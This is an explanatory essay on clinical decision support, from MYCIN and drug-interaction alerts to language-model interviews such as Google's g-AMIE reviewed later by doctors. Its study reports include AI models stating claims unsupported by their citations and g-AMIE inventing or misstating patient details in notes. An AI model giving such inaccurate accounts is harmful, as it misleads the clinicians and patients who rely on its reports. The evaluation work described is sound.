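The best-known early advisory program was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s. It recommended antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors have to treat these infections before the laboratory finishes identifying the organism, so they choose antibiotics on incomplete evidence.

MYCIN had several hundred rules, which its developers wrote with infectious-disease specialists. One rule was roughly that if an organism is rod-shaped, does not hold the purple dye in a Gram stain and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from its goal of finding out which organisms needed treatment. It looked for rules that could identify an organism, then tried to establish whether their conditions were met, either by using other rules or by asking the doctor.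 It therefore asked only questions relevant to a conclusion it was testing.

When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their strengths *x* and *y* with the formula *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). If the first rule supported *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.6, and a second rule, based on where the infection entered the body, supported it with a strength of 0.7, the combined strength would be 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. Each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the total never exceeds 1, which represents certainty. The strengths expressed how strongly the specialists felt that the evidence supported the conclusion, and were not probabilities. When the program asked a question, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was working on.

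In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. They collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less experienced people and the patients' actual doctors. Eight outside specialists then judged every plan without knowing who or what had produced it. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable in 65% of judgements (52 of 80), against 42.5% to 62.5% for the Stanford specialists. With only ten cases, MYCIN's lead of two judgements over the best specialist is not meaningful, but it was evidently working at about a specialist's level. About a third of judgements went against even MYCIN's plans, which also shows how much specialists disagreed.

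Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. It ran on a shared research computer and had no connection to patients' records, so a doctor had to leave her work, find a terminal and type in answers for perhaps half an hour. Nobody had settled who would be liable for a bad recommendation, and somebody would have had to keep the rules up to date. Doctors had little reason to use MYCIN when they could telephone a colleague. The programs that did spread were much simpler, but they used data already in the record and gave advice automatically.

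### How an alert works

Suppose the amlodipine patient also takes 40 mg a day of simvastatin, the cholesterol drug. The doctor enters the amlodipine renewal in the electronic record and clicks to sign it. The click triggers the software to compare amlodipine with the patient's listed medicines, allergies and sometimes test results.

The computer then applies its rules, which hospitals usually buy as a database of drug pairs graded by severity. Amlodipine raises the amount of simvastatin in the blood, which makes muscle damage more likely, so US labelling limits simvastatin to 20 mg a day for people taking both. A crude rule raises an alert whenever the two drugs are prescribed together, while a better one also checks the simvastatin dose and raises an alert at 40 mg but not at 20 mg.

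Next, the software displays the warning. An interruptive alert opens a window that the doctor must deal with before she can go on, while a passive one is a line of text that she can ignore. She can cancel the order, change a dose or override the alert, often giving a reason from a menu. A hard stop is an alert that she cannot override. Finally, the software logs the alert, her response and the time, so the hospital can later see how often doctors override each rule.

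The software depends on the accuracy of the record at every step. If the patient stopped taking simvastatin last year and nobody removed it from the list, the alert is false. Alerts can also reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminded hospital doctors to check a new patient's home medicines. It fired if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part, and one version also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician looked at the record.

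### How much alerts change

The best estimate of the benefit comes from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020). It pooled 122 controlled trials, with about 1.2 million patients, of all kinds of decision support, including reminders to offer a vaccine or order a test. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 17. Thirty of the trials also counted patients who reached a clinical target, and that gain was smaller. According to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2010 review found an improvement of just under 5%, so ten years of further development made little visible difference.

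Some systems did a great deal of good and others did none, so the average of 5.8 points is a poor forecast for any one system. Reaching one extra patient in 17 can also be worthwhile if the advice costs little to give and the care matters. The commentary by the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS) reports that an accompanying editorial was harsher, calling the performance disappointing and attributing it to the difficulty of building good tools inside commercial record systems.

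Another likely cause is that clinicians often don't use the advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, put uptake at 34.2%. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so for most trials nobody can tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians didn't look at it. Uptake was higher where developers had checked that the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate.

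The standard measure for prescribing alerts is the override rate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

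These high override rates don't necessarily mean that clinicians are making mistakes. In one outpatient study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rates were nearly identical, so they don't show whether clinicians were dismissing unhelpful alerts or good advice.

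A doctor who overrides an alert may still be following its advice. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If those reasons were sincere, doctors took the advice and still prescribed the drug in about 60% of overrides, though some no doubt picked whichever reason would close the window fastest.

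Clinicians can harm patients when they wrongly override alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 28.5% put the patient at risk of very low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, only five examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

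### Alert fatigue, and what designers can do about it

Critics of alerts object less to any single warning than to the effect of all of them together. If most warnings are worthless, a clinician learns that she can safely close the window, and she begins to do it before reading. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms build up, until clinicians miss the warnings that could prevent harm. A new alert therefore has a cost even if it is sometimes right, because it makes people pay less attention to the others. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice when it is wrong, is the opposite failure.)

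*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites an extreme example from another source. At a large academic hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about four of the remaining 12 would matter, or one in three instead of one in 12, and a doctor might well read them.

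Even so, the excess of alerts is understandable. If a hospital switches off a drug interaction warning and a patient is later harmed by that interaction, there is an obvious person to blame, whereas blame is much harder to place when a doctor misses an important warning because she has closed 40 others that day.

Another remedy is to divide alerts into tiers, so that only the dangerous ones block the doctor's way. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, shows how much the tier matters:

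| Level of alert | Flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The top row mostly shows that the barrier stopped doctors, not that they agreed with it. A strict rule also needs to be right, because it will block the combination even for the rare patient for whom it is the best choice. In the bottom row, the hospital showed its doctors 52,146 reminders, which stopped 517 prescriptions. The study recommends keeping low-risk matters at this level to avoid interrupting people, but the hospital could probably switch off most of these reminders and lose very little.

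Designers can also fix individual rules. Many allergy alerts concern a drug that the patient has since taken without trouble, and software that finds this in the record could suppress them. A warning is most useful while the doctor is still choosing, before she has explained the plan to the patient. Requiring clinicians to justify an override may also help. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* summarises a review of 162 randomised trials in which the more successful systems tended to do this, and to advise patients as well as practitioners. That is only a correlation, though, and demanding reasons for every trivial alert would surely make the fatigue worse.

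The amlodipine visit shows the difference a good rule could make. Suppose the doctor cut the simvastatin to 20 mg long ago, but the hospital's rule checks only for the pair of drugs, not the dose. The patient mentions her swollen ankles, the doctor starts the renewal, and the simvastatin alert appears, as it does every time. The doctor clicks "patient has tolerated this combination" and carries on. The software has interrupted her about a problem she has already solved, and it can't help with the swelling because the patient only mentioned it aloud. The doctor then decides to add a loop diuretic for the ankles, which would begin the prescribing cascade.

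A more useful rule might fire when a doctor places a new order for a loop diuretic for a patient who has started or increased amlodipine in the past few months and has no record of heart failure or kidney disease. It shouldn't fire for thiazides, a milder type of diuretic, because doctors often combine them with amlodipine to treat high blood pressure, and nearly all of those alerts would be false. The alert could show the date when the amlodipine dose went up to 10 mg, state that diuretics do little for swelling from this drug, and include a button that changes the amlodipine order to 5 mg. It should also prompt the doctor to check for other causes of the swelling.

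Even this rule can be dangerous for a patient with undiagnosed heart failure, who meets all its conditions but may need the diuretic. If the doctor follows the advice without examining her, the alert has made things worse. So the alert should present a side effect as a possibility and leave the conclusion to the doctor. The doctor should also be able to override it easily by choosing "suspected heart failure" as the reason.

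Writing rules like this for every drug and side effect would take a very long time. A language model that reads the doctor's notes, as AI Consult does in clinics in Kenya, could detect the swelling without a rule written for it. But it could also raise many more false alarms than any rulebook.

### Reference tools that answer a typed question

Reference tools based on language models, such as OpenEvidence, respond only when a clinician asks a question. This makes them more like MYCIN than like an alert, but the clinician can ask in a sentence and read the answer within a minute.

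She might type, "Ankle swelling six weeks after raising amlodipine to 10 mg. Would a diuretic help?" The software uses this to search journals, guidelines and drug labels, and picks out the passages that seem most relevant. It gives them to the language model along with the question. The model writes an answer with citations so that the doctor can check the sources.

The search may miss the best study or find one about patients quite unlike hers, and the model may then claim more than the passage supports. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support in the sources it cited. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, and specialised tools search a more reliable collection, so the figure is probably lower now. But a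 false claim with a real citation is harder to catch than one with no citation, because the reference looks like proof until somebody reads it. According to Henry's account of its June policies, the AMA wants decision support tools to give physicians enough information to judge the advice, which may include the data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence.

Reference tools cause no alert fatigue, since the doctor has asked for the answer. But they only help with doubts she already has. A doctor who is sure that swollen ankles call for a diuretic won't ask about it, while a well-designed alert would reach her anyway. If she does ask but leaves out the patient's breathlessness, she may get a sound, well-cited answer that doesn't fit the patient.

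### Telephone triage from a script

In telephone triage, the software supplies the questions and a person reads them out. People in England call 111 when they need urgent medical help but don't think it is an emergency. A health adviser, who is a trained call handler without a clinical qualification, usually answers and works through a program called NHS Pathways.

The program starts with questions about signs of immediate danger, such as heavy bleeding or severe trouble breathing. The adviser then selects the main symptom, and each answer determines the next question. The questions cover more serious explanations first, so the call rules out emergencies and doesn't try to reach a diagnosis. It ends with a "disposition", the service's term for a type of care and a time limit, such as an ambulance now or a family doctor within a day. A directory then lists local services that can provide that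 care.

A caller with swollen ankles who gave only reassuring answers would probably be advised to contact a pharmacist or a family doctor, even if nobody on the line knew that amlodipine causes swelling.

Health advisers may rephrase a question or probe a vague answer, but they may not skip questions or choose a less urgent outcome because the caller sounds fine. If they are worried or the answers don't fit, they can pass the call to a nurse or paramedic, who can ask any question and change the outcome. The claim that the clinician decides and the computer advises is therefore true of these clinicians, but hardly describes a call handled entirely by an adviser. In that case, clinicians who never hear from the caller have made most of the judgements in advance, by writing the script.

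The case for a strict script is that it lets a service answer far more calls than its nurses could, and gives callers with the same symptoms the same questions at any hour. Its weakness is that it errs towards caution, because it can distinguish a frightened caller from a very ill one only by their answers, and the people who write it have good reason to send both to hospital. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner and colleagues, 2013) compared four pilot areas with similar areas that didn't yet have the service. Ambulance crews attended 2.9% more incidents in the pilot areas, and visits to emergency departments did not clearly fall. Clinicians now recheck many of the less urgent ambulance outcomes before the service sends a vehicle, which restores some clinical judgement to the process.

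Advisers also do more than the rules suggest. Pope and colleagues (2013) observed call handlers for *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* and found that the handlers used their own experience to make the software fit the caller. An adviser has to decide whether "a bit puffed" counts as breathless, and she can hear whether the caller is stopping for air between words.

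## The view that AI should interview the patient and a doctor approve the result later

When a computer only advises, a clinician must still see the patient, ask the questions and record the answers. Much of this work is asking routine questions, such as when the trouble started, what makes it worse and which medicines the patient takes. A language model can ask them at any hour, and a patient who types slowly doesn't keep anyone waiting. Supporters of delayed approval would therefore have an AI system interview the patient and leave the doctor to make the decision, which requires her training and licence. She reads the result when she has time, then either approves a plan or sees the patient herself.

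Doctors already work this way with other clinicians. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, point out that physicians commonly oversee nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe) and physician assistants. In some places a physician has to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals they propose. Delayed approval would extend this requirement to everything an AI system would tell a patient about her own case. It also puts a doctor's name on every decision, which the medical associations insist on.

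Doctors approve the result later because live supervision takes so much of their time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, for which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Such a service can talk to only as many patients as its doctors can supervise. With delayed approval, 50 patients could give their histories on a Sunday night and a doctor could start reviewing them on Monday morning. The drawback is that the patients would have to wait until at least Monday to be told what is wrong or what to do.

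### An interview without advice

The most detailed design for this is g-AMIE, which Vedadi and colleagues built at Google. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for interviewing patients by text chat, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". The guardrail bans individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis of the particular patient or a recommendation about her care, such as a drug, test, referral or change of habits. The system uses several copies of one language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions for different jobs.

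Suppose the amlodipine patient opens the chat on Sunday evening and types that she needs more tablets and that her ankles have swollen. The interview has three phases.

In the first, the system takes a general history, covering the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each message, it rewrites a running summary of what the patient has said and uses it to decide whether to ask another question. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

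In the second phase, the system tests that list. It updates the possible diagnoses and the summary at every turn, and looks for questions that would distinguish between the diagnoses. For swollen ankles, the list would probably include the drug, heart failure and a clot in a leg vein, so the system would ask about breathlessness and whether both legs are affected.

In the third phase, the system reads its summary back to the patient, asks her to correct it, and invites any last questions. It finishes by telling her that a doctor will receive the transcript.

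The patient will surely ask whether the tablets are to blame, and a model trained to be helpful may well tell her, even if instructed not to. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every message before it is sent. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts so that the chat doesn't stall. When one patient actor asked whether her problem could be something serious, like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it understood the worry but couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

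It is often unclear what counts as advice. To test the guardrail agent, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, and the three agreed on about 80% of them. The agent was right 96% of the time, but it was scored against the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most, so a stricter test would probably have produced a lower score. In the later exam, g-AMIE told an actor that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful, which is mild and sensible but arguably a recommendation.

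The ban can also reduce safety. Suppose the patient asks, "Should I stop taking them until I hear from the doctor?" For most patients the answer is no, because stopping amlodipine suddenly can be dangerous. But "keep taking your tablets" is a recommendation about her treatment, so a strict guardrail would block it and leave her to decide for herself overnight. A real service would need replies that its doctors had approved in advance, including one that tells a patient with chest pain or severe breathlessness to call an ambulance rather than wait until Monday.

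### The note and the review screen

After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note, a format that most doctors learn in training. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan. The agent writes the first two sections from the transcript, then works out the assessment and plan from the transcript and those two sections together. Last, it drafts a message to the patient in plain language. For the amlodipine patient, the note might read:

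- Subjective: both ankles swollen for six weeks, worse in the evening, not painful. Amlodipine raised from 5 mg to 10 mg two months ago. No breathlessness.
- Objective: home blood pressure 128/78, reported by the patient. No examination.
- Assessment: swelling caused by amlodipine is most likely. Heart failure and kidney disease are less likely.
- Plan: reduce amlodipine to 5 mg, recheck blood pressure in two weeks, test kidney function.

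The objective section is thin because nobody has examined the patient. In its exam with patient actors, g-AMIE often left this section empty, even when the actors had readings to report, and it was the only section where human clinicians wrote better notes. Video could help a little, since a camera might show whether pressing a thumb into the patient's ankle leaves a dent. The practice cases in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a later test of AMIE, include guided physical examination.

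To design the screen on which a doctor reviews all this, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten outpatient physicians and gave each 20 minutes to sketch an ideal version. The physicians all wanted a SOAP note and access to the whole conversation, and they wanted to be able to edit the note. The resulting "clinician cockpit" shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit any part of the note or the draft. At the bottom, she chooses whether to send the message or ask the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

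The transcript lets the doctor check the note. Suppose the patient typed, "a bit puffed on the stairs, but I've put on weight", and the note said "no breathlessness". A doctor who read only the note would lower the dose and send the message, and might miss the first sign of heart failure. g-AMIE made at least one such mistake in the exam. It overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as a reason why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Invented or misremembered details were about as common in its notes (12.5%) as in those of nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%), and less common than in those of early-career doctors (21%). In the cases Vedadi and colleagues examined, the reviewing doctors consistently corrected such details.

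Seven of the reviewing doctors gave interviews afterwards. They liked the familiar format but found the editing tiring, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. g-AMIE tended to put the patient's story into one long paragraph, and they would have preferred bullet points. They also wanted more than two choices at the end, such as telephoning the patient, booking a test or calling an ambulance. In the amlodipine case, for example, a doctor who notices the remark about the stairs needs to ask one or two more questions before she decides, but she can only choose between a finished answer and a whole new consultation.

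### The simulated exam

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with patient actors and 60 scripted cases. Half of the cases were conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle by themselves. Each actor went through the same case three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 doctors who had about five years' experience or less, and once with one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants. All the clinicians worked under the same ban on individual advice, and then wrote a note and a message to the patient.

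Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the results on the cockpit screen without knowing whether a person or a program had done the interview. They had instructions to act as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Then 19 independent doctors graded everything.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
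| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

A Gemini model marked the diagnoses in the first row by comparing each with the answer in the script. This is fairly easy to do, and the human graders also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. The red flags were ten questions per case that could point to something dangerous. Vedadi and colleagues note that a good clinician wouldn't be expected to ask even most of them, so 64.2% is less alarming than it looks. The fourth row is only an agreement rate. Reviewing doctors sent the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages just as often as g-AMIE's, although g-AMIE's diagnoses were right much more often.

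The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including on empathy and listening. It wrote much longer replies than the clinicians and repeatedly expressed sympathy.

These are large differences, but Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, say the results probably underestimate the clinicians. None of the clinicians had training in this way of working. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions, and practising doctors are used to telling patients what they think. One doctor in the exam told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he or she would order blood work, before any reviewer had approved it. That broke the rules of the exam but would be normal in a clinic. Vedadi and colleagues call the arrangement an "AI-centric workflow" and warn against using the results to judge how well doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants do their real jobs.

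Typing also suits a language model better than a doctor. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) indicates how much the medium may matter. In its 120 telehealth encounters, 30 for each of four arms, primary care physicians equalled or beat the AI systems in every domain of consultation quality. Physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, and the better of the two AI systems scored 73%. For management plans, the scores were 90% and 82%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the system was not g-AMIE, but the result makes it likely that some of g-AMIE's lead came from consulting by text.

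A bigger gap in the exam is that it doesn't include ordinary consultations. A health service deciding whether to adopt delayed approval needs to know whether an AI interview plus a doctor's review gives better results than a doctor who simply talks to the patient. The exam instead compares the AI with people who had to take histories without saying what they thought, an unusual task that they were doing for the first time.

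### What the reviewing doctors changed

Across all three groups, the reviewing doctors judged that about 40% of the sections they looked at needed a change that mattered clinically, most often in the plan. But in the 60 AI cases, their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it the same in 43.

The same doctors improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and about 17% of the others'. Part of the reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses had less room for improvement. If a draft is very good, almost any change that affects its quality will make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call regression towards the mean.

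Many of the edits had other purposes. The reviewing doctors often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. They also added warnings about when to seek urgent care and corrected invented details. Their changes improved g-AMIE's follow-up advice but generally made its choice of tests worse. The independent graders judged that in 43.3% of the AI cases the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. However, the graders and the reviewers may have had different clinics in mind, since nobody had told the reviewers which tests or appointments were available. The reviewers also had no training in the task.

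So the exam gives little evidence that approval makes the diagnosis more accurate. Whether review helps overall depends on how many wrong plans doctors correct compared with how many good ones they make worse, and on whether they miss errors because the draft looks convincing. Supporters can still argue that a doctor is there to catch the rare dangerous plan and to answer for the decision. Sixty cases are too few to learn much about rare dangers.

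### How much time a doctor saves

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full consultation by text chat. The reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 4 of the 60 cases. If each of those takes as long as a full consultation, the time saved falls to about a third.

Even this may be too generous, because hardly any doctor consults by typing. Typing is slow, and the doctor in a text chat spends much of her time waiting for the patient. If she could deal with the same problem aloud in 60% of the time, which the exam did not measure, reviewing the AI's work would save her no time. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were so long.

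*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that AI drafts saved physicians no time. Three physicians reviewed drafts of reports for 24 cases and scored them at 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant as good as their own usual work. They still took as long as before, because they were responsible for the contents and had to check everything. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". The study was small and covered a different task, but the same problem applies to any approval step. A doctor can save more time by skimming instead of checking every line against the transcript, but then contributes less.

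A careful check of the amlodipine patient's case might take the doctor two or three minutes. She reads a short transcript, looks up when the dose changed, and confirms that the AI asked about breathlessness and got a clear answer. This is quicker than an appointment, unless she has to book one anyway to look at the patient's ankles.

### Real patients in Boston

Three of the main studies of AI interviews with real patients, in Boston, in western China and at a virtual clinic run by the Californian hospital group Cedars-Sinai, did not test delayed approval. In each, every patient was due to speak to a doctor after the AI interview, so the doctor could ask her own questions instead of relying on the transcript. Among the studies discussed here, only the g-AMIE exam tested a doctor's later approval as a substitute for a consultation, and its patients were actors.

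In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients who had booked urgent appointments for a single problem completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version was not barred from giving advice, and at the end of the chat it told patients which diagnoses were possible, as something to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

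A separate physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI badly upset the patient, if it might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Nobody had to stop a chat. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the supervisors spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

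This is encouraging, but even after 100 conversations without a stop, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100. Staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health problems. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Nobody in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would send the right people there. Getting that wrong is the most serious mistake when the doctor doesn't read the transcript until the next day.

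For the 98 patients who also had their appointment, three physicians reviewed the medical records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. It was AMIE's first choice in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and on its list of up to seven in 90%. These figures may be slightly too high, because in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on the judgement of a doctor who had no confirming test and had received AMIE's list before the visit. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the study has since appeared in *The Lancet*.

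AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Graders who didn't know the source found no clear difference between AMIE's plans and the doctors' in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors could examine the patient and read both the patient's record and AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat. A system without access to the record can learn that a patient's amlodipine dose went up two months ago only if the patient remembers it. Vedadi and colleagues' design had the same limitation, so a health service would want to connect the AI to the record before relying on it.

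The study provides little evidence about saving time, because one doctor watched the chat and another saw the patient. It does show that the handover can easily fail. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. Staff were emailing the documents, so a better connection to the record system would probably fix much of this. Doctors found the preparation helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys. Some doctors disliked getting the transcript at a different time from their usual preparation, because they had to review the same patient twice. Delayed approval would avoid this for patients who never need a visit, but not for those the doctor decides to see.

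### Shorter consultations in China

The largest of these studies is a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients who are about to see a hospital specialist. In China many people go straight to a large hospital without seeing a family doctor, so the specialist starts with no referral letter. PreA takes a history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a referral letter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,138 patients at two hospitals were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists.

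Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report, compared with 4 seconds on the control group's sheet. Including reading time, they spent 65 seconds, or 24%, less time on each patient. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could use the chatbot by themselves.

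Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who join a trial may differ from those who don't, or may work faster during it. Patients waited about 34 minutes in both groups.

The shorter visits didn't seem to bother anyone. Patients who had used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 without it, although they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69, against 1.73 for the control sheet, but this gap is less impressive than it looks because the control sheet listed only the patient's age and sex. Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists were copying PreA's conclusions, and found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had received a report and the notes of those who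 hadn't.

The trial is good evidence that an AI interview can save a doctor time in a very busy hospital. It is weaker evidence for delayed approval, because the specialist still met the patient and could ask about anything the report left out. Fifteen seconds may be plenty of time to prepare for a conversation, but it would be very little time to approve a new prescription for a patient the doctor will never speak to.

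### Advice below the edge of the screen

At Cedars-Sinai's virtual clinic, patients spend five minutes answering about 25 questions on an app and then see a doctor by video. The app, made by K Health, suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals to the doctor. It uses statistical prediction models and written rules, not a large language model. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared these suggestions with what the doctors did in 461 visits in the summer of 2024 (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025).

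Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. The two scored the same in about two thirds of visits, while the AI did better in 20.8% and the doctor in 11.3%. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while doctors were better at adapting when the patient said something new on the video call.

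The comparison favours the AI in several ways. It covers only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, for which the system had already proved accurate, so it would have excluded the amlodipine patient. It also leaves out 133 visits in which the system wasn't confident enough to give full recommendations. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees did the rating.

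It is also unclear whether the doctors saw the AI's suggestions, because they had to scroll down to find them and nobody recorded whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care*. If doctors rarely scrolled down, the study mostly compares the AI with unaided doctors, who might have done better with the advice in front of them. If they usually did, they read the advice and often replaced it with something worse, as the reviewing doctors sometimes did with g-AMIE's diagnoses. A screen that makes the doctor open the AI's plan before finishing the case, as the cockpit does, would at least show which of these is happening.

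## The view that computers should decide some cases alone

Reviewing doctors in the g-AMIE exam made the AI's diagnosis worse about three times as often as they made it better. If that is typical, requiring a doctor's approval takes up the doctor's time and makes care slightly worse. Some people conclude that computers should make certain decisions without anyone approving the individual case.

Supporters of this view disagree about how many decisions computers should make alone. Some would include most of the thinking a doctor does, while others would include only single, tightly defined tasks, a few of which regulators have already accepted.

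### The argument in *JAMA*

The best-known statement of the broad version is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Medical Economics lists its authors as Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They reply to the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided doctors to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class".

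Their argument starts from the claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks:

- getting the relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. They also claim, based partly on pooled studies of people working with AI, that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. A doctor correcting the AI's errors would therefore tend to add more errors than she removes.

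Having a person review an accurate AI's decisions can make the results worse. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, the reviewer has five chances to improve the result and 95 to spoil it. To do more good than harm, she has to be good at telling which five are wrong. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall might still manage this if she is better at spotting one kind of mistake, such as a breathless patient whom the AI has recorded as healthy.

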